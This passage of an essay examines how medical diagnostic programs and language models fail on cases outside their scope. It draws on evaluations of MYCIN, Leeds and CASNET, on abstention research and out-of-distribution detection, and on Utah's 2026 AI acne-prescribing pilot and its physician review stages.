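| New sites | The program's accuracy depended on local patients, terms or habits |
| Trials of the user with the program | Users follow wrong answers, ignore right ones or enter the wrong facts |

In a 1990 doctoral thesis, *The interpretation of data in intensive care medicine*, Chelsom points out that testers who choose cases to fit a program's scope cannot test whether its knowledge base is complete. Random cases from the place where the program will be used may reveal gaps, but they may not include the rarer diseases it covers. Chelsom recommends starting with random cases, then adding selected ones for the missing diagnoses. A test of Chelsom's own program, which interpreted measurements of blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity, used 51 random cases from an intensive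 care unit and nine from published literature.

The source of the cases had been a concern for some time. In a review submitted in 1978, Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, of a US Navy medical laboratory, tabulated 58 tested diagnostic programs and examined, among other things, how accuracy was related to the source of the test sample. A sample can be used to measure *q* only if it includes everyone for whom a doctor would have consulted the program. A sample of consecutive patients who turned out to have meningitis would again contain only cases within the program's scope.

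*Boundary cases.* For MYCIN, a boundary case might be the patient with bleeding around the brain, and for the ulcer program it is the man with the heart attack. These cases deserve the most attention because people extend their trust from one case to others that look similar. The builders are poorly placed to write them, because if they forgot a disease when making the list, they will probably forget it again when making the test.

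The developers of CASNET, a program for the eye disease glaucoma, let outsiders supply the test cases. At a meeting of ophthalmologists, experts typed in difficult cases from memory and judged the program's diagnoses, rating it competent in 77 percent of 44 cases. Chelsom calls this a far stiffer test than MYCIN's, even though it looks less thorough. It probably still did little to test CASNET outside its scope, because eye specialists at a demonstration of a glaucoma program would mostly have recalled glaucoma cases.

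In one real consultation, MYCIN dealt reasonably with one possible infection but did not account for another. *what MYCIN says*, an email from Shortliffe to a colleague (1981), describes a run of the program on an infant with suspected meningitis. MYCIN concluded that a virus was the most likely cause, recommended no antibiotics, and advised repeating the spinal tap within 8 to 24 hours. The hospital's doctors had started antibiotics, partly because the infant probably had a urinary infection as well. Shortliffe explained that MYCIN "knows nothing about infections at other sites".

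According to the email, an intern apparently thought waiting might have been reasonable without the second infection. A judge who considered only the meningitis could therefore have approved MYCIN's advice. However, the transcript shows that MYCIN's questions included whether anyone suspected an infection at a site that had not been cultured, and the answer entered was no. The result of a test with two diseases therefore depends on which facts the tester chooses to enter, as well as on how the program uses them.

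Testing an expert system with nonsensical input is more useful when the values entered cannot occur together than when the patient is a bicycle, because typing errors and faulty instruments can produce impossible combinations. Chelsom's program included "measurement error" among its possible conclusions. When it had only the carbon dioxide level, it gave measurement error a probability of 19 percent, and it dropped that conclusion once two further values fitted together. A tester could change one of those values and see whether the program again gave measurement error as a possible conclusion.

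A program with a fixed list of diseases is easy to test on cases outside that list. A tester could delete appendicitis from the Leeds program and run the 85 patients who had it. Every answer would be wrong, so the tester could see which diseases the program chose instead, how much confidence it reported, and whether anything in the output might have warned a doctor. Repeating this for each disease on the list would provide hundreds of out-of-scope cases with known diagnoses. These would mostly involve common diseases, however, and builders tend to leave out rare ones.

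Critics of MYCIN's first study wanted a test outside Stanford because prescribing habits and the drug resistance of bacteria vary from region to region. The third study used judges from elsewhere, but all its patients came from one county hospital. The Leeds program was less accurate in other hospitals, which shows why tests need patients from other sites as well as outside judges.

Outside judges matter, though, because a program can seem better than it is when judged only by an expert who helped build it. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests, agreed with the expert who had supplied its knowledge in 96 percent of 144 cases, and with an independent expert in 89 percent. The two experts agreed with each other in 92 percent.

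In *Field trials of medical decision-aids*, Wyatt and Spiegelhalter (1991) argue that only clinical trials can measure a decision-aid's effect, and report that developers seldom ran such trials before distributing their programs. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps from first design to general release, the fifth of which tests whether users find the system acceptable. It reports that essentially no expert system had been formally assessed at that step.

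Chelsom compares testing to the approval of a new drug, with laboratory tests first and then a controlled trial. The large study of the Leeds program in eight centres was one of the few to reach the trial stage. It also shows why a trial needs the right comparison group. After four months, doctors who had only the structured forms and performance feedback did about as well as those who also used the computer.

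An average can also hide harm to out-of-scope patients. Suppose nine of the 300 patients in a trial, or 3 percent, are out of scope, and doctors would diagnose five of the nine correctly on their own but only one with the program. If the program also helps them correctly diagnose ten more of the other 291 patients, overall accuracy rises by two percentage points and the trial looks like a success. No one would notice the harm unless the researchers reported the results for the nine separately.

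Most of these tests look only at the final answer. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, proposes also examining the program's intermediate conclusions and the structure of its reasoning, partly to judge whether the approach would work in a larger field. Two programs can be right about the same hundred patients even if one diagnoses an ulcer from positive signs and the other does so because nothing else on its list fits. Chandrasekaran also warns against the "superhuman human" fallacy of comparing a program with an ideal expert who does not exist. Testers should therefore give boundary cases to doctors too, since they may also miss most of them, as the senior clinicians at Leeds did.

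When a test exposes a gap, the rules builders add to close it can interfere with older rules. *The Problem of Evaluation* therefore recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after each change.

### Medical exams without the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the correct choice, which left 68 usable questions. Six language models answered both the original and altered versions.

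All six models did worse on the changed version. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 93 to 84 percent, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 96 to 79 percent. Llama 3.3 fell from 81 to 43 percent, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have scored the same on both versions, because both required the same clinical reasoning.

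That is probably too strict. Imagine a student who knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the student picks the most plausible option and is right half the time, for a total of 80. If the right answers are removed, the student will notice on the 60 questions but will still pick the most plausible option on the other 40 and get them all wrong. The score drops to 60, although the student knows as much medicine as before. The drop therefore shows how much of the original score came from comparing options. Doctors would presumably lose some marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any.

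In the changed questions, "None of the other answers" was always correct, so a program that chose it every time would have scored 100 percent. A better test of whether a model can recognize when all the other answers are wrong would also include questions in which that option appears but is incorrect.

The six models are now well out of date, and ordinary exams have become too easy to separate the better models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. But changing the format still affects scores. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks. The strongest models did better than human experts on two benchmarks in the usual multiple-choice format, but much worse on the same questions without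 the answer choices.

The strongest models could also reconstruct about a quarter of the questions when given only the four answer choices, which suggests that some of the questions were in their training data. Models that did this well also tended to have high multiple-choice scores. Part of the drop in scores without the choices may instead come from the questions themselves, since a question that asks for the best of four treatments can have several defensible answers without the list.

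*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) included questions with no correct option, on which the model was supposed to abstain. Accuracy fell substantially for every model except Med-Phi, which improved on the Polish exams but not on the English ones. The researchers suspect that a bias from its mainly English training interfered with their method. A model can therefore score well on abstaining by accident, because of how it responds to the format.

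These results resemble the closed-list problem but have a different cause. The Leeds program could not reject all seven of its diagnoses. The language models could choose "none", and often had the knowledge to do so, but still picked a listed answer. Patients do not give a chatbot four options to choose from, so the test without choices is closer to ordinary use. It shows that exam scores overstate how well models answer open questions, though a model that scores lower without choices may still answer them better than many doctors.

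### Can anyone sample the cases outside the scope?

A sceptic might object that nobody can test a program fairly on out-of-scope cases, because the possible cases are unlimited. They include every disease not on the program's list, every combination of diseases, and diseases nobody has discovered yet. Any set of test cases would depend on what its author thought to include.

But the silent failure rate depends only on the cases that users enter, so a tester can estimate it from a sample of those cases, without a catalogue of all other diseases. In the Leeds trial, 8 of the 304 patients had unlisted diseases. If the 304 were typical of the patients for whom the hospital's doctors would use the program, the true share was probably between 1 and 5 percent.

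The objection is stronger against estimates of *r*, the share of out-of-scope cases that a program flags. Eight patients are far too few to estimate it. If the program had flagged four of them, the true share could have been anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. Testers therefore have to add constructed cases or delete diseases from the list, and a program that flags 90 percent of these cases might flag far fewer real ones. They can at least report the result separately for each kind of case, so that readers don't take a high score on nonsense cases as evidence that the program flags real ones, such as heart attacks.

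They can also do without *r* by assuming that the program gets every out-of-scope case wrong. If it is 95 percent accurate in scope and flags nothing, and 5 percent of its cases are out of scope, the silent failure rate is just under 10 percent. A hospital could decide whether to accept that figure without knowing what the out-of-scope cases would be.

In-scope cases are practically unlimited too, which is why R1's 50 test orders were a poor guide to later orders. People still accept samples of in-scope cases, and judge a sample by its size and how it was chosen.

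However, sampling cannot rule out a rare and deadly case. An emergency that does not appear among 300 consecutive patients could still affect 1 percent of patients overall. A program used on 10,000 patients a year might then be applied to 100 such cases. Some dangers will therefore be found only after doctors have begun to use the program, and only if someone compares its answers with what the patients turned out to have. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends an extended period of trial use before general release, to gain experience with far more cases than a formal test can include.

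## How a program can be designed to recognise its limits

Trial use reveals a gap in a program's abilities only after the program has been used on a real patient it can't handle. A program that recognised such a patient could warn the doctor before anyone acted on its answer. Bundy argues that an AI system therefore needs an internal model of its own scope, so that it can detect when a case is beyond its abilities and either ask for human help or advise the user to stop. Bundy also wants designers to have a duty to tell users about a system's general limitations and to make the system give a specific warning when someone asks it to work outside them.

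A warning is useful only if somebody has time to respond. Bundy recalls missile early-warning systems that reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, but people on duty could stop any retaliation. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, would have had to act within seconds, too fast for a human check. A doctor using a diagnostic program usually has at least a few minutes, so the harder problem is getting the program to recognise a case outside its limits.

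### Entry conditions and an "other" category

The simplest model of scope is a set of conditions that someone checks before the consultation starts. The builders of the invented ulcer program could have the user confirm that the patient is under 50, that the pain has lasted more than a week, and that there is no sweating or breathlessness. The man with the heart attack was sweating, so the program would not calculate a probability for him. The check takes a minute, and the builders can write it without data on heart attacks.

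Such conditions catch only the dangers that the builders foresaw, and they exclude some patients the program could have helped, since many people with ulcers are over 50. They work best when they rely on plain facts, such as age or pregnancy. A condition like "the pain comes from the stomach" requires the user to make part of the diagnosis.

An "other" category, like the one in the Marburg program for bleeding, lets the program itself check whether a case is outside its limits. It can catch diseases that nobody thought to ask about at the start, if past patients in the category had similar findings. But the doctor can't tell from it how urgent a case is, because the program would label both a heart attack and a pulled muscle "other".

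### When to refuse an answer

The standard rule for when a program should decline to answer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. According to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a machine should refuse to answer when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

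Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *E*, and a refusal costs *R*, perhaps the price of having a specialist see the patient. If the program's best answer has probability *p*, giving that answer costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average. Refusing is cheaper when this is more than *R*, which means when

*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

The threshold for answering is 80 percent if an error is five times as bad as a refusal, and 99 percent if it is a hundred times as bad. A program that assigned a probability of 45 percent to duodenal ulcer and 40 percent to gastric ulcer would refuse at either threshold, which is sensible because the findings hardly favour one over the other.

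The rule works only if the program's probabilities are accurate, and the Marburg program's were too high. With a threshold of 0.8, it would have refused 60 of its 95 patients and still been wrong about 31 percent of the rest. If its probabilities had been accurate, that error rate would have been below 20 percent.

The heart-attack patient shows a different weakness. The ulcer program gives him an 85 percent chance of a duodenal ulcer, so it answers if the threshold is 80 percent. But that figure only compares a duodenal ulcer with the other two diseases on the program's list. A threshold of 90 percent would stop this answer, but it would also stop the answer for the ordinary ulcer patient who gets the same 85 percent.

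Raising the threshold further doesn't solve the problem. If the man's findings were ten times rarer in gastric ulcer and functional dyspepsia, the program would give duodenal ulcer a probability of 98 percent. If heart attack were also on its list, that probability would still be only about 23 percent.

### Abstention by language models

Language models can answer "I don't know", but their training may discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A refusal then scores the same as an error, so Chow's threshold is zero and a model should always guess to maximise its score.

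Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 0.8, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose four. A guess with probability *p* of being right would then earn *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Answering only above the threshold applies Chow's rule.

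OpenAI's summary of that paper compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent, got 22 percent right, and got 26 percent wrong. Ranked by right answers alone, the older model would come out slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

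*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no answer, rested on a false premise or left out a necessary fact. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step reduced their abstention by 24 percent on average, though a carefully written instruction helped. Those models are now old, but the 2026 study of Polish medical exams found a similar weakness in nearly all the models it tested when questions had no correct option.

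Developers can train a language model to abstain more often by changing how they score it, but no change in scoring would let the ulcer program account for a disease it cannot represent.

### Measuring how unusual a case is

When the ulcer program divides by the total, it discards a measure of how likely the findings are if the patient has one of the listed diseases. This total is about 0.07 for the ordinary ulcer patient and about 0.0007 for the man with the heart attack. If the program kept it, it could flag anyone whose findings were less likely than those of 99 percent of past patients, which would probably include the man with the heart attack.

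A builder can also work this check into the probabilities, by adding an "other" category that makes no assumption about which findings go together. Suppose the form has five yes-or-no questions. There are 32 possible sets of answers, and the new category treats them all as equally likely, at 1/32 each. If it has a prior of 0.05, and the builder scales down the other priors to make room, the two patients come out very differently:

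| | Man with the heart attack | Ordinary ulcer patient |
|---|---|---|
| Duodenal ulcer, three diseases on the list | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Total likelihood under the three diseases | 0.00071 | 0.071 |
| "Other", once added | 70% | 2% |
| Duodenal ulcer, with "other" added | 25% | 83% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the program now gives no answer for the man but still answers for the ordinary patient. The builder needed no past heart attack cases for this.

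The check measures rarity, though, and some rare cases are in scope. A threshold that passes 99 percent of in-scope patients still flags about 10 of every 1,000. If another 30 patients are out of scope and the check catches 80 percent of them, 24 of the 34 alarms are correct. If only 3 are out of scope, two or three of about 12 alarms are correct, and doctors may start to ignore the alarms.

It also misses cases outside the program's scope when their findings are ordinary. A woman with a bleeding ovarian cyst may have the same pain, nausea and tenderness as many people with appendicitis, so a program for abdominal pain would calculate a normal total for her. The program might miss the heart attack too if the form didn't ask about sweating.

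With long forms, a bizarre case can even get a higher total probability than a typical one. Suppose a form has 100 independent yes-or-no questions, and ordinary patients answer yes to each with a probability of 40 percent. A typical patient answers yes to about 40 questions. A form with no yeses, perhaps because a clerk skipped every question, is about 11 million times (1.5⁴⁰) as likely as any particular form with 40 yeses, so a check for low total probability would pass it. Comparing the number of yeses with the usual number would catch this form, but somebody has to think of that comparison.

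Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found a real case of this kind in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had been trained on.

Many newer detectors use an existing classifier. Some flag an image when the classifier is unsure of its label, and others when the classifier's representation of the image is far from those of its training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise both methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Measuring distance can also fail, because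 the classifier had no reason to learn features that distinguish animals from aeroplanes. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of images from outside the classifier's categories did not remove the problem.

The ulcer program's builders could have the same difficulty when choosing questions for the form. If they keep only questions that help tell the three listed diseases apart, they may drop the one about arm pain, even though it would be very useful for noticing a heart attack.

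### Explanations and stated uses

Bundy also wants AI systems to explain their reasoning in terms that users can understand and agree with. Whether an explanation reveals a case outside the program's scope depends on what it includes. The ulcer program would reassure the doctor if it truthfully reported only that duodenal ulcer is about ten times as probable as the next disease on its list. If it also reported that only 2 in 1,000 people with duodenal ulcers have these findings, the doctor might reconsider the diagnosis.

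A program's explanation cannot include facts that the program cannot represent. MYCIN could have printed every rule behind its recommendation of two weeks of tetracycline for cholera without mentioning fluid loss. Dijkstra's experiments suggest that people who see a list of rules may feel less need to check the answer.

A statement of intended use is easy to write, and a hospital can read it before buying the program. "For adults with long-standing stomach symptoms" would be enough to keep the ulcer program out of most emergency departments, where far more patients would fall outside its scope. The statement helps less with an individual patient, because the doctor still has to judge whether that patient fits the description. Someone must also update it as the program changes. XCON kept growing for years, and Bundy points out that warnings and explanations will have to keep pace with systems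 that increasingly improve themselves.

### Users who misjudge what a system can do

These measures mostly assume that users describe the case correctly and understand the program's terms. In *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986) thought designers could not count on this, because users might not have a well-formed problem, an accurate idea of what the system can do or a good understanding of the subject. A menu suits someone who can state a problem at once, take the answer and leave. Finin and colleagues wanted a conversation in which both sides could find and correct misunderstandings.

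They argue that a responsible person does not accept advice without being able to question it. In one example, a tax adviser tells a married taxpayer to file as a single person. The taxpayer asks why, and learns that the wedding took place after the tax year in question. A user can also ask hypothetical questions, such as what would change if the taxpayer postponed the wedding until January 1. Such questions help the user find out which facts the adviser has considered. A doctor could likewise ask the ulcer program whether its answer would change if the pain spread to the patient's arm. If the probability stayed at exactly 84.5 percent, the doctor would have found a limit of the program.

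Finin and colleagues also reproduce part of a medical interview in which a patient reports diarrhoea and bleeding. The physician later asks what the patient means by diarrhoea, and the patient replies that it was not really diarrhoea but a gassy feeling, with something that may have been mucus. A program with a box for diarrhoea would have recorded a yes. A check for unusual findings would not have flagged that answer, because diarrhoea and bleeding often occur together.

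When a user types a word that the system doesn't recognise, the system can let the user equate it with a familiar word, guide the user through defining it, treat it as a possible database entry, or ask the user to rephrase the question. Finin and colleagues give the example of a naval database that does not recognise "Who commands the Kennedy?" until the user equates it with a question about the ship's captain. Rephrasing helps when the system has the fact and lacks only the word, but it can hide the problem when the system lacks the fact too. If the ulcer program did not recognise "pain in the left arm" and the user changed it to "pain", the program would lose the only clue that the case was outside its scope.

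A system can explain its own terms. TEXT, an experimental program, could define the terms in a naval database. When a user asked what an aircraft carrier was, it gave the range of lengths and displacements and the first two characters of the hull number, but it did not mention aircraft taking off. An attentive user would learn how the system defined the term and how little information it had about the ship.

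Finin and colleagues warned that a better interface would not be enough, because designers would often have to adapt the reasoning and the knowledge base to support such conversations. The warning still matters now that language models can hold these conversations easily. If someone put a fluent model in front of the old ulcer program, the model might discuss the man's arm pain at length and then pass on a diagnosis that the program had reached without using that information.

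### A narrow design in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved Nolla Health's AI system to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The design combines a narrow task, entry conditions, referral to doctors and later checks.

In a Utah pilot, patients answer a medical questionnaire and photograph their faces from five angles. An app then scores their acne from clear to severe and chooses a treatment. It has a list of eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot accepts only adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, and excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems. Zach Boyd, who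 directs the state's AI office, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that acne was very common and comparatively low-risk.

The short list limits the harm that a wrong prescription can do. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But every medicine on the list is for acne, and other conditions can look like acne. Rosacea can cause red bumps on the cheeks and nose, and some skin cancers look like a spot that won't heal.

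If the app is unsure about the skin condition, it connects the patient with a clinician, according to Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* adds that cases outside the app's criteria also go to a doctor. A rash that isn't acne should therefore lead to a referral if the app has some doubt about it. But if the app confidently mistook rosacea for acne, it would presumably write the prescription.

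The company's description of the app could also confuse users about its scope. Digital Trends reports that Nolla offers prescriptions and skincare plans for redness, wrinkles and dark spots as well as acne, but the Utah pilot is only for acne. Someone with rosacea could reasonably conclude that the app covered their condition.

A later check may catch some of these mistakes. Patients report their progress every week, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying that those who don't get the results they want are passed to a clinician. A person using acne cream on rosacea would probably end up in that group. A few weeks' delay seldom does much harm with rosacea, or even with the slow-growing skin cancers that most often look like a spot, but this check would come far too late for a heart attack.

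Physicians also review the app's work, less closely at each stage, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. At first, two physicians check every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. This stage covers 100 patients, according to HealthDay. For the next 400, the app sends the prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, they check a sample of at least 10 percent. For the app to move to the next stage, its decisions must match the physicians' at least 95 percent of the time, and it must catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and has to go straight to a physician.

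The app could meet the 95 percent condition even if it failed on other rashes. Suppose 3 percent of patients have something other than acne and the app treats them all for acne. It could still agree with the physicians about 97 percent of the time. NDTV Profit reports agreement of over 96 percent in the company's own tests, which could hide the same kind of failure, though Digital Trends reports that when clinicians disagreed, they made only minor adjustments.

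The rule about hard stops is stricter, but few of the 100 patients will test it. If 3 of them should be stopped, and the app misses one such patient in five, it has a 51 percent chance of missing none of the 3 (0.8³). Over all 500 patients, with 15 to stop, its chance of missing none drops to about 4 percent. The second stage is therefore much more informative than the first, but in that stage patients may receive a wrong prescription before a physician sees it.

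The final stage is less sensitive. If 1,000 patients used the app in a month, the same miss rate would give a wrong prescription to 6 of the 30 who should have been stopped. A 10 percent sample would include none of the 6 more than half the time. NDTV Profit reports that physicians will also see the cases that the app escalates because of uncertainty, but the app would have detected no problem in these 6 and so would not have escalated them.

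The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla reasons to respect the app's limits. It relaxes the rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal, and it forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's outputs. Bundy's duty concerned warnings. The liability clause goes further in one respect, because a warning in the terms of service would not release Nolla from liability for a bad prescription.

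### Does recognising a foreign case take the missing knowledge?

To recognise a case that looks ordinary but falls outside its scope, a program may need to know about the disease its builders left out. If it knew about heart attacks, for example, it would have little need for a separate warning about them. A model of the program's scope would then have to contain much of medicine, and the builders would face the same problem as the Pittsburgh team.

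Brooks makes a similar argument about AI in general. He contrasts chess, a closed world where no unexpected piece can turn up on the board, with the open world of driving, where a car may meet a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam. Human drivers handle these with abilities that have little to do with driving. Brooks calls the fixes for such rare cases "AI-complete", roughly meaning that they require a system more powerful than the one they would produce.

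Brooks's remedy is to limit each system by controlling where people use it. The Utah pilot does this, but somebody still has to decide who qualifies. Bundy mentions a related idea, a "big switch" that sends each task to the right narrow program, and reports that researchers generally consider it inadequate because it does not combine different kinds of thinking as people do. The switch would also have to recognise a heart attack to send the case to the right program.

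The objection holds for cases that nobody foresaw and that look normal in all the recorded data. Many other cases can be detected with much less knowledge. A program can flag an 18-year-old loan applicant who reports twenty years in the same job by subtracting one number from the other. It can identify a pregnant patient by asking one question. A routine ECG would catch many heart attacks, even if the ulcer program knew nothing about hearts.

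The designers needed broad knowledge to choose these checks, but they needed it only once. Doctors already know which emergencies are most often mistaken for indigestion, so a hospital can write a short list and test for them. The same approach works badly on Brooks's open road because nobody could finish the list.

A check can also be crude if an unnecessary referral does little harm. Acne usually comes with blackheads or whiteheads and rosacea usually doesn't, so an app could refer every patient whose photographs show neither. It would send some people with acne to a clinician unnecessarily. According to KSL, Nolla has clinicians available by telehealth around the clock, so most of those patients would face only a short delay. In Chow's terms, *R* is small, so the app can refuse often.

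Broad knowledge is also much easier to obtain than it was in the 1980s. A current language model could read the notes on the man with upper abdominal pain before the ulcer program ran, and would very probably suggest ruling out a heart attack. A hospital might still want the ulcer program for the patients the model lets through, if it had measured the program's accuracy on ulcers. But it would also have to test the language model as a gatekeeper, using patients just outside the program's scope. A model that answers medical questions well may still let too many of these patients through, since the tests of abstention show that broad knowledge does not ensure that a model will refuse when it should.
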